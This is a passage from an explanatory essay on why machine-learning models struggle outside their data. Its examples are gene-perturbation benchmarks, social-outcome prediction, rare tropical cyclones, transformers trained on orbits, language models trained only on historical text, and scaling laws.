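The levels are logarithms. If a gene's normal level is 5.0, and it rises to 6.0 with A and 5.5 with B, the formula predicts 6.5 with both. Every network had a substantially larger error than the formula, even though the formula uses no data on pairs.

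The formula cannot predict surprises, where the effect of a pair of genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. The researchers found 5,035 of these among 124,000 measurements, or about 4%. None of the networks identified surprises better than a rule that always predicts no change from normal. They rarely predicted that a pair would have a stronger effect than the sum, and such predictions were seldom correct.

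If unexpected effects are this rare in other gene pairs, experiments on single genes already show most of what pairs do. But these 124 pairs may not be typical of all 200 million, and researchers looking for drug combinations are often interested in the pairs that behave unexpectedly.

Another test asked for the effects of altering genes that no training experiment had altered. Here one baseline gave the same answer for every gene, the average result of all the training perturbations. Another was a linear model:

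*Y* ≈ *GWP*ᵀ + *b*

*Y* is a table of expression levels, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. *G* describes each measured gene with ten numbers, *P* describes each altered gene in the same way, and *b* is the average. Fitting the linear model means finding *W*, a table of only 100 numbers. None of the networks consistently beat the linear model or even the average.

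The networks looked better in earlier tests partly because the baselines were weaker. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven networks, compared that network's predictions for single genes with those of an older network, a model of gene interactions and a rule that predicts no change. It did not compare them with the average of other perturbations.

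The only method that consistently outperformed the others was the linear model with *P* taken from experiments that had altered genes in a different cell line. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped little. This fits the causal hierarchy theorem, since undisturbed cells provide observations, whereas perturbations are interventions. Using the perturbation data also made the task easier, because the model could draw on experiments with genes missing from its main training data.

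Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from what they describe as cancer cell lines. They asked the networks' developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that careless use of the models explains their results. Other groups have reached similar results. In *Systema*, simple averages performed about as well as three established models across ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method from their team at Pfizer beat the leading networks.

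### How the scoring can mislead

Some researchers blame the scoring for part of these results. *Diversity by Design* (2025) warns that common measures give high scores to models that predict the average. Many perturbations cause similar changes, such as a general stress response. If these shared changes account for 64% of the variation in a typical result, a model that always predicts them will have a correlation of √0.64, or 0.8, with the actual result, although it uses no information about the particular gene.

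Measures of error can also hide real knowledge. Take only the part of the response that is specific to each gene, and scale it so that its variance is 1. The average baseline predicts no specific response, so its mean squared error is 1. If a model predicts specific responses of the right overall size, with a correlation of *r* with the true ones, its error is

1 + 1 − 2*r*

With *r* = 0.4, the error is 1.2, so the model does worse than predicting the average, despite having learned something. Shrinking its predictions to 40% of their size reduces the error to 1 − *r*², or 0.84, which is better than predicting the average, even though the model knows no more about genes than before.

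This gives some support to a 2025 reply, *Deep learning-based genetic perturbation models do outperform uninformative baselines on well-calibrated metrics*. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, lists many benchmarks that are unfavorable to foundation models and a few newer ones that are favorable, and describes the question as open.

Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, found a more basic problem. Many methods predict one average result per perturbation, and the scoring program copies it to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 normal cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. A negligible difference might have a statistic of 0.5, which chance would equal or exceed 62% of the time. The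 copying raises it to 3.8, which chance would produce about once in 7,000 tries. On one measure affected by this, the winning method changed in 87% of comparisons when the researchers counted thousands of genes instead of 50.

After allowing for the problem, they compared eight methods on six datasets. The best overall was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, using the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of known gene functions. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), the predictions of a linear model given gene descriptions from a language model had a correlation of 0.515 with the measured changes, compared with 0.460 for the best deep network. Both results suggest that published knowledge about genes contains information that the networks had not learned from expression data.

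Developers often report better results for their own models. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that its model outperformed the leading alternatives in every setting tested, but the same model was among the eight that Panagopoulos and colleagues compared. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports that its network outperformed others on nearly all measures on two large datasets but came second on a smaller one. Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* reports that a model trained on over 564 million cell states captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple average. That is the company's own figure, though its academic partners also used the model to find drugs that made resistant tumour cells vulnerable to an immune therapy.

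Some researchers care more about success of that kind than about average accuracy. Jessica Theodoris, who led the development of the foundation model Geneformer, told Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026) that such models are valuable because they point to new directions. Experiments on heart cells supported some of Geneformer's suggestions. A model can be useful in this way even if most of its predictions are poor, as long as its top predictions are right more often than a biologist's best guesses. The benchmarks do not measure whether they are.

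### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute set up a competition to test models on measurements it had not yet released. For the 2025 round, it lowered the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells. BiopharmaTrend reports that teams could train on the results for 150 genes and had to predict the rest, with 100 genes reserved for the final test.

More than 1,200 teams submitted results to Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on average error, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. One of these rewarded predictions that were easy to tell apart, and a team showed that enlarging every predicted change improved the score. The winners combined neural networks with ordinary statistics. Models improved at identifying which genes respond, but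 did not consistently beat naive baselines on all measures.

The 2026 round, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), used cell lines for which teams had no perturbation results. For those lines, teams saw only unperturbed cells and a list of genes, but they could train on any other data. According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, public experiments on another cell line had already altered 277 of the 300 genes in the final test, so the difficulty was to predict how the response would differ in the new cells.

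The top five teams all started from responses measured in other cells and adjusted them. Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.44. The next six teams scored between 0.31 and 0.33. Illumina attributes its win to its own perturbation data from more than 200 cell lines and to a new algorithm. But two independent researchers came second using public data from 128 studies, which they had carefully made comparable. The third-place team had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, and also combined the model's predictions with existing experiments.

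Even the best models were poor at predicting how cell types differ. In the validation round, the ten leading models' predicted responses to the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the measured responses. Noise probably explains some of this difference, since it makes any two measurements look less alike. Still, an adviser to the Arc Institute said the models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

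### Predicting what will happen to a family

The Fragile Families Challenge was an earlier disappointment for social scientists. Matthew Salganik of Princeton University and many colleagues published its results in 2020. The challenge used a survey that has followed a few thousand American children and their families since birth. Teams received thousands of variables on each family and had to predict six outcomes from a later round, which the organisers kept secret. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that 160 teams took part, with methods ranging from sociological theory to machine learning with many variables. The best entries predicted only slightly better than a simple model with a few variables.

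Three of the outcomes were yes-or-no events: layoff, job training and eviction. The challenge judged these predictions by how far they improved on the Brier score of a constant guess:

score = 1 − (model's Brier score / constant guess's Brier score)

About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, so a constant guess of 6% has a Brier score of about 0.0564. Suppose a model correctly divides the families into two equal groups, one with a 9% risk of eviction and the other with a 3% risk. Its Brier score is about 0.0555, an improvement of only 1.6%. A charity deciding where to offer help could use that threefold difference in risk, so a model can learn something useful while barely improving the Brier score. But this does not explain why thousands of extra variables added so little to the simple model.

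There are several possible reasons. A parent might lose a job because a factory closed after the last interview, so the information did not exist at the time of the survey. The survey might have missed or poorly recorded something that did exist, such as a neighbour's help with a child's schoolwork. Or the answers might contain useful patterns that no team could find, because a few thousand families are too few to identify reliable combinations among thousands of variables.

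Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 carefully selected families from the same long-running study. They conclude that the families' stories suggest sources of unpredictability that may apply widely. Interviews can uncover causes that no one thought to include in a questionnaire, but they can't show how much each cause contributes to prediction error across thousands of families. A surprising event may also seem more decisive in hindsight than it was.

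The challenge predated modern language models, which can use records that earlier methods could not easily handle. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports predictions from essays by members of a group born in Britain in 1958. According to its full title, these predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. The essays had been available all along, so part of what seemed to be a lack of data was the lack of a way to read them on a large scale.

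That result does not show that the Fragile Families teams could have done much better. An essay is direct evidence of how well someone writes and reasons, but it may contain little information about whether they will later be evicted. The researchers also caution that people born in 1958 had different educational paths from today's pupils. The main findings held in a subset of 1,618 people with complete records, although accuracy varied more.

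### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI weather models learn from decades of reconstructed global weather, which include many ordinary days but few or no examples of the most extreme storms. To see whether this matters, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data and tested it on such storms. Their paper, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, uses "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

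The model failed to forecast the strongest storms after training only on weaker ones. It had partial success when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, so it could apply to that basin some of what it had learned from strong storms in others.

An example shows why the second task is harder. Suppose that every storm in the training data starts with winds below 50 metres per second and strengthens by 10% over the next 12 hours. One rule applies this growth to all storms, while another applies it only to storms that start below 50 metres per second. Both rules fit the data perfectly, but for a storm that starts at 60 metres per second, the first predicts 66 and the second predicts 60. Data on strong storms from another ocean would show which rule is right, just as one labelled string would have distinguished the two parentheses rules.

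Combining records from several oceans also makes the data more likely to include a strong storm. If a basin has a 1% chance each year of a storm of a certain strength, 40 years of records from that basin will contain none with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. Another 40 years of records would reduce this only to 45%. With 40 years of records from six similar, independent basins, the chance of finding no such storm is 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%.

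Storms that behave unusually can cause the same problem as unusually strong ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested the AI model Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall than conventional models, which calculate the weather from physical equations, but it did worse than they did on rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

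More recent models have done well on actual cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three of them on 178 storms. Two that weather agencies could use in daily forecasting beat a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide. These models had trained on strong storms, so their success is consistent with the removal experiment. Physics-based models may still have an advantage in the hardest test, an event beyond anything on record. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a study titled *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

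### What would close each gap

The evidence points to a different remedy in each case.

| Case | More data of the same kind | A new kind of measurement | A better learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Helps most when it covers new types of cell | Likely to help | Some room |
| Life outcomes | Probably helps a little | Likely to help, up to an unknown limit | Small gains so far from survey data |
| Rare storms | Too slow in any one place | Helps with details of observed storms | Likely to help, if it uses physics or simulations |

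For cells, the value of more data depends on what the data cover. A model could learn how a liver cell differs from a stem cell from experiments that perturb many types of cell, but not from more copies of the same experiment. Illumina's win supports this but does not prove it, because Illumina had both the largest collection of such data and its own algorithm. Nobody has run Illumina's algorithm on the runner-up's data, or the runner-up's algorithm on Illumina's data.

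Better measurements could also help. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models, says that many current methods detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. If a method has a 40% chance of detecting each molecule, it will miss a gene with two RNA copies in the cell 36% of the time. Measuring many cells still gives a good estimate of the average, but it does not show what was happening in any one cell. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (October 2026) announced $1.8 billion for new measurement technology and data on more types of cell.

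A better learner might also get more from the perturbations that biologists have already measured. *The Delta Gap* (2026) tested a method that predicts the effect of a new perturbation from the most similar known ones. The method scored 0.211 when a neural network's predictions were used to choose the known perturbations, and 0.592 when the true answers were used. The existing experiments therefore contain much better matches than the network found, but no one knows how much of the gap a model could close without the true answers.

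For life outcomes, the 2020 result suggests that better algorithms alone would gain little from the same survey. A larger survey would make rare combinations of circumstances easier to learn, and richer records, such as essays, could add information that questionnaires miss. Neither would reveal an accident that has not yet happened. Researchers do not know how much of the error is irreducible. If several very different methods stopped improving at the same level, even with much richer records, that would be evidence of a limit, but the Fragile Families data cannot provide this test.

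Forecasters must wait for rare storms to occur before they can measure them, but they have equations that apply to strong and weak storms alike. Requiring a learned model to obey those equations would give a reason to choose one rule over another when both fit the records. Simulations could also supply the missing examples. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In their weather model, the storm then took a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the United States in 2012. Its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, a sign of a stronger storm. They suggest using such simulated storms as training data.

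Simulated storms are only as accurate as the model that produces them. Weather models approximate processes too small to represent directly, such as those inside individual clouds, and forecasters have tuned these approximations to observed weather. The approximations may be less accurate for a storm stronger than any on record, and only observations of such a storm could confirm whether they are.

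## Whether models trained on observations find the laws behind them

Forecasters can simulate record-breaking storms because they already know the governing equations. A model that learned such equations from observations could predict events outside the range of those observations without being given the equations. Accurate predictions do not prove that a model has learned them, because an incorrect rule can fit all the existing data and still fail on new cases.

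### Two rules for the same planets

In 1619 the German astronomer Johannes Kepler published a rule linking the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun. If *T* is the planet's year in Earth years and *a* is its average distance in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun), then

*T*² = *a*³

Kepler worked with six planets, using positions that the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had measured without a telescope. In the following century, the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode promoted a different rule, which gives a planet's distance from its place in the sequence:

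*a* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Venus has *n* = 0, Earth 1 and Mars 2. The rule skips *n* = 3, where no planet was known, and makes an exception for Mercury by dropping the second term.

| Body | *n* | Distance by the rule (AU) | Actual distance (AU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | none | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
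| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.54 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

For Uranus, Titius's rule gives 0.4 + 0.3 × 64 = 19.6 AU, about 2% too far. Astronomers then found Ceres, now classed as a dwarf planet, in the gap between Mars and Jupiter. By 1845 the rule had correctly placed two bodies that were unknown when Titius proposed it, so an astronomer could reasonably have trusted it. But for Neptune it gives 0.4 + 0.3 × 128 = 38.8 AU, 29% too far. Kepler's rule gives a year of 84.1 Earth years for Uranus and 165.1 for Neptune, both within about 0.2% of the true figures.

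Isaac Newton's theory of gravity explains why Kepler's rule lasted. For a planet of mass *m* in a circular orbit of radius *r* around a star of mass *M*, the star's pull must equal the force needed to bend the planet's path into a circle:

*GMm* / *r*² = 4π²*mr* / *T*²

Rearranging gives *T*² = (4π²/*GM*) *r*³. The planet's mass cancels out, so the rule holds for every planet of the same star, including undiscovered ones. The theory does not require the spacing that Titius and Bode described.

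Unlike Kepler's rule, Newton's theory covers moons, tides and falling objects as well as planets. Researchers therefore need to test a model on something other than a planet's next position to find out whether it has learned Newton's theory.

### Testing what a model treats as alike

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position well, even in systems it had never seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move.

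The researchers then tested the model with an inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task. In one of their simpler experiments with this probe, a walker moves along a line of five squares. The moves "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both take the walker from square 1 to square 3. A model that tracks the walker's position should treat both sequences alike, even though they look different.

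The probe works as follows:

1. The researchers choose what the model should have learned to track, in this case the walker's square.
2. They give each square a random label, either 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences according to where the walker ends up.
3. They train a copy of the model on these 100 examples.
4. The copy labels a set of new sequences.
5. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels, each time starting from a fresh copy of the original model.
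6. They check whether sequences that end on the same square usually get the same label, and whether those that end on different squares often get different labels.

The second check in step 6 detects a model that gives every sequence the same label. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart, although the move it gave the highest probability was always legal. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

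For the orbits, the transformer should have learned to track the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, because under Newton's laws these determine what happens next. Each new task was to output a different weighted sum of these quantities. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple model that received the quantities directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

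### Five laws of gravity from one model

A more direct test was to ask for the force on a planet. Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to describe its predictions. The program ran on five samples of solar systems and found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was

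*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

Three of the five formulas did not include distance. But a simple method that looked up the two most similar known cases led to Newton's law in all five samples when it received the true masses, positions and velocities. The examples were therefore sufficient for a learner that already had the right quantities.

The orbits contained almost no information about the planets' masses. A light planet and a heavy one can follow the same path, because the planet's mass cancels out, but the force on the heavy one is greater. The researchers partly allowed for this by giving the model two force values from each test system, enough to work out the effect of the mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their masses can be inferred from their motion. The formula was still wrong. In it, the force fell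 exponentially with distance and depended on only one of the masses.

In a small additional test, three LLMs from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt did not identify these numbers as forces. In the published example, the force is 0.0000291 when the squared distance from the sun is 728.3. Anyone who guessed an inverse-square law could predict the force at the last position, where the squared distance is 656.5:

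0.0000291 × 728.3 / 656.5 ≈ 0.0000323

Most of the LLMs' predictions were poor. Their training text almost certainly explained Newton's law many times, but they did not identify it as relevant. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

A model may track only what its training task requires. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the moves of Othello, a board game in which different positions can allow the same legal moves. When they then trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

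A model that does poorly on the probe can still have learned something useful. Training on Othello moves did not improve the transformer's probe scores, but it raised accuracy from 75% to 96% on a new task, judging which colour had more pieces on the board. Among the types of trained network, though, those that did better on the probe also tended to do better on such tasks.

### Design changes that made forces appear

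Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to its design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. At the start of training, the model had no information that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had reconstructed only a blurred map of space, in which a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the model could not accurately calculate a force that depends on them.

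More data could improve the map, but finer intervals increased the amount needed. In experiments with simple waves, an equally good map took about 2.2 times as much data when the number of intervals doubled. The researchers avoided the problem by giving the transformer coordinates as ordinary numbers.

This also made small errors grow until planets fell into the sun or flew away, because the model predicts an orbit one step at a time and uses each prediction as input for the next. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the model to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the model beat the version with intervals at every amount of data tested.

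The transformer now predicted well, but it still did not represent forces precisely. That changed when the researchers let it see only the last two positions instead of the last 100. They measured how accurately a linear formula could read various quantities from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect:

| Positions the model could see | Force on the planet | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
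| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given 100 positions, the model seemed to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as Kepler might have done, but when given two, it seemed to calculate the force, as Newton would have done.

Newton's laws of motion explain why two positions make such a difference. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

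Without gravity, the planet would continue in a straight line, and the first two terms would be enough. A network given only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, so it must compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

### Whether the changes give away the answer

Two of the changes, using ordinary coordinates and using noise, give the model little information about the law. A researcher could make both without knowing the law, because position is continuous and measurements contain errors in almost any physical problem.

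The limit of two positions is a much bigger hint. It builds in the assumption that the recent past is enough to predict the future, a central feature of Newton's mechanics. The network still had to learn from the orbits how gravity weakens with distance. But a researcher who did not know Newton's laws would have had little reason to choose two positions. Liu and colleagues found that the model with the longer record, which fitted ellipses, made more accurate predictions, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

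The simulations were also simpler than the original ones. Every star had the same mass, so a planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the data that Vafa and colleagues used, the heaviest stars could have ten times the mass of the lightest, so a model given two positions would need at least a third, or the star's mass, to work out how strongly the star pulls.

The evidence for Newtonian forces is also of a different kind. The researchers looked for force inside the network because they knew it should be there, and they acknowledge that this method cannot find an unknown law. The network did not produce an equation. A linear formula may also recover a quantity that the network does not use for its predictions. The researchers did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so nobody knows whether the new model would pass it.

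An earlier network did lead to Newton's law of gravity, as Vafa and colleagues note, but its designers had built in his laws of motion. AlphaFold 2 also relied on some geometry that its designers supplied. Building in part of the answer helps when scientists know that part, but it makes success weaker evidence that a model could find a law nobody knows.

The model that fitted ellipses matched its data because a single planet under Newton's gravity moves in an ellipse. Fitting an ellipse and applying Newton's law therefore predict the same path, so the orbits do not show which method to use elsewhere. Adding a third body would distinguish the two methods, because three bodies that pull on each other do not generally follow ellipses.

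### Three bodies

In 2026 one author published an informal comparison of several networks trained on simulations of three bodies. One was a graph network, which explicitly represents the effect of each body on every other. Another was a transformer, which had to learn these pairwise effects. When both had about 37,000 parameters and were trained on 20 million samples, the graph network was clearly better, and the bodies in the transformer's predictions sometimes wiggled in empty space as if orbiting something.

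The next experiment used a larger transformer, with a million parameters, and three times as much training data. The training simulations lasted 10 seconds, and the test simulations lasted 30. The graph network was still more accurate for about the first 10 seconds, but after that the transformer had smaller errors in both position and energy. The extra data and parameters made up for much of what the transformer's simpler design lacked.

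The transformer still broke the laws of physics. In one simulation, a body suddenly veered away with nothing nearby to pull it. Another began with bodies arranged like the Sun, Earth and Moon, all moving in the same plane. Gravity acts along the line between two bodies, so it cannot pull any of them out of that plane. The transformer moved the Earth and Moon out of it immediately. The graph network kept the bodies close to the plane but sent the Earth towards the Sun.

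This was one person's experiment with small networks, and the comparison was not entirely equal because only the transformer had access to eight past states. The experiment suggests that a model can predict well beyond the length of its training examples without having learned the exact law. The Sun, Earth and Moon arrangement revealed this gap between prediction and knowledge of the law because it was unlike the training data.

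### Could a model have discovered general relativity?

Language models learn from text in which people have already explained many of their observations. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether such a model could find a new law. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said he would regard an AI that succeeded as artificial general intelligence. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) also propose testing whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs.

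Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that Einstein did not find general relativity by looking for patterns in data. Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost everything astronomers had measured. The one known exception, the unexplained part of the rotation of Mercury's orbit, is less than a ten-millionth of the angle Mercury travels around the Sun in the same time. A model trained to reduce its prediction error would have gained almost nothing by replacing Newton's theory.

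It might also have explained the error by adding an unseen planet, as astronomers did. That was a reasonable guess at the time, because they had found Neptune by studying irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

The theories themselves contained a stronger clue. In Newton's account, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with the special relativity that Einstein published in 1905. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that an AI might notice such a contradiction in the scientific literature. He also thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions, but he argues that language models cannot come up with those assumptions. His account of the history supports the claim that the assumptions were difficult to come up with, but it cannot show that no language model could do so.

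Observations still helped Einstein check his ideas. His 1913 draft of general relativity failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and in November 1915 his revised equations succeeded. A model trained on text up to 1911 could make the same check, because the measurements of Mercury were already decades old. It could also read Einstein's 1907 suggestion that acceleration and gravity have the same effects, so the test would start partway through the discovery.

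### Language models trained only on old text

Several teams have trained models with historical cutoff dates, though none is close in size to the leading modern systems.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion |
| GPT-1900 | about 1900 | 3.3 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion |
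| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion |

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest asking such models for inventions that came after their training cutoff, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machines Alan Turing described in a 1936 paper. They have not reported that talkie produced any of these. They did test whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write Python programs after seeing a few examples.

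Given 100 attempts at each problem, these models solved far fewer than models trained on the web, but their results improved slowly as model size increased. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. For example, given a program that enciphers text by shifting each letter five places, talkie produced the deciphering program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse operations, although it is a very small step beyond the example.

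These models are also weak at existing science. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that TypewriterLM got 28% of the harder questions right on a multiple-choice test of school science, where guessing would give about 25%. Talkie got 36%. Some questions may involve ideas or wording from after the cutoff, but a model that struggles with school science would probably fail to discover general relativity even if its training data contained enough clues.

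### Keeping later knowledge out

If a historical model produced a modern theory, researchers would have to rule out that the theory was in its training data. Old books can contain later introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. TimeCapsuleLLM produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", even though its training texts dated from 1800 to 1875.

Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents with phrases from after 1930, but it missed some. An early version of talkie could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his first term. The larger version could also produce some facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany.

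Luo and colleagues checked for leaks by measuring each model's surprise at descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise is the same −log₂ penalty that language models are trained to reduce, divided by the description's length in bytes, so a 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ scores 1.5 bits per byte. The historical models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while that of a modern model, Llama 3.1, varied little with the events' dates. Levine and colleagues had used the same kind of measure to study how well talkie predicts the future. Its average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

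These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly worked, but an average cannot rule out a small leak. A single misdated physics textbook could contain all of general relativity and hardly affect the average score for thousands of political and cultural events. Surprise may also rise because later events involve unfamiliar names and words. Luo and colleagues therefore added a recall test of 1,744 questions about what an event was and when it happened. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign of leakage. A search for relativity would need similar questions about physics in the decades after the cutoff.

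Later knowledge can also enter when researchers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to rate talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that the ratings influenced talkie's behavior. A smaller version began writing in the numbered lists common on modern websites. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues required almost every word of the example answers to appear in a source passage from before 1913. But Claude wrote the first 1,000 instructions to go with those answers, and people then checked the instructions for modern knowledge.

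The questions put to a model could contain part of the discovery it is meant to make. Someone who asks a model to explain Mercury's orbit with curved geometry has already supplied one of Einstein's main ideas, much as limiting a model to two positions supplied part of Newton's mechanics. A fairer test would give the model the scientific problems of 1911 without singling out the ones that later proved important.

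Failures by larger historical models would be more informative, but the supply of old text is limited and much of it is badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on text from conventional scanning software was 30% as effective as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that they can collect more than a trillion words and word fragments from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A much more capable historical model would have to learn more from the same text or practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

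## What data limits imply for forecasts of AI

The amount of text from before 1931 is fixed, and modern text grows slowly, so anyone who forecasts that AI will keep improving has to explain what future models will learn from. Forecasting what a very capable AI could achieve in the world is a separate problem, because an AI could become far better than people at medical research and still have to wait years to find out whether a drug works.

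### What ten times more text buys

Developers of language models measure text in tokens, which are words or word fragments and average about 0.8 words in English. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from DeepMind, gives a formula, known as a scaling law, for how well a model will predict text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the model's average loss per token, where the loss on a token is −ln *p* and *p* is the probability the model assigned to it. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by training models of many sizes and fitting the formula to the results.

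*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding text often doesn't determine the next word. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from training for one pass over a limited amount of text.

The constants that DeepMind published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the results. The margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. A summary of the same work, Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, gives the corrected formula:

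*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built with this research, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the corrected formula gives these losses:

| Training tokens | Extra loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 trillion | 0.175 | 2.073 |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 14 trillion | 0.032 | 1.931 |
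| 140 trillion | 0.014 | 1.913 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.899 |

Increasing the training data from 1.4 to 14 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.043, which raises the typical probability the model gives the correct token from 13.9% to 14.5%. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than half as much. A forecast that used DeepMind's original constants instead of the corrected ones would put the first reduction at 0.078, nearly twice as large.

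A bigger model makes better use of the extra text. With ten times the parameters as well as ten times the tokens, the loss falls to 1.886, but training takes about 100 times as much computation. DeepMind advised using about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that this advice holds despite the errors.

The loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires difficult reasoning, like the culprit's name at the end of a detective novel, and a better model raises its probability of predicting these tokens correctly from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, although the model has gained an important ability. The formula also assumes that the extra text comes from the same training distribution, so it can't be used to estimate how much a model would gain from a kind of record it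 has never seen.

### The forecast that text would run out

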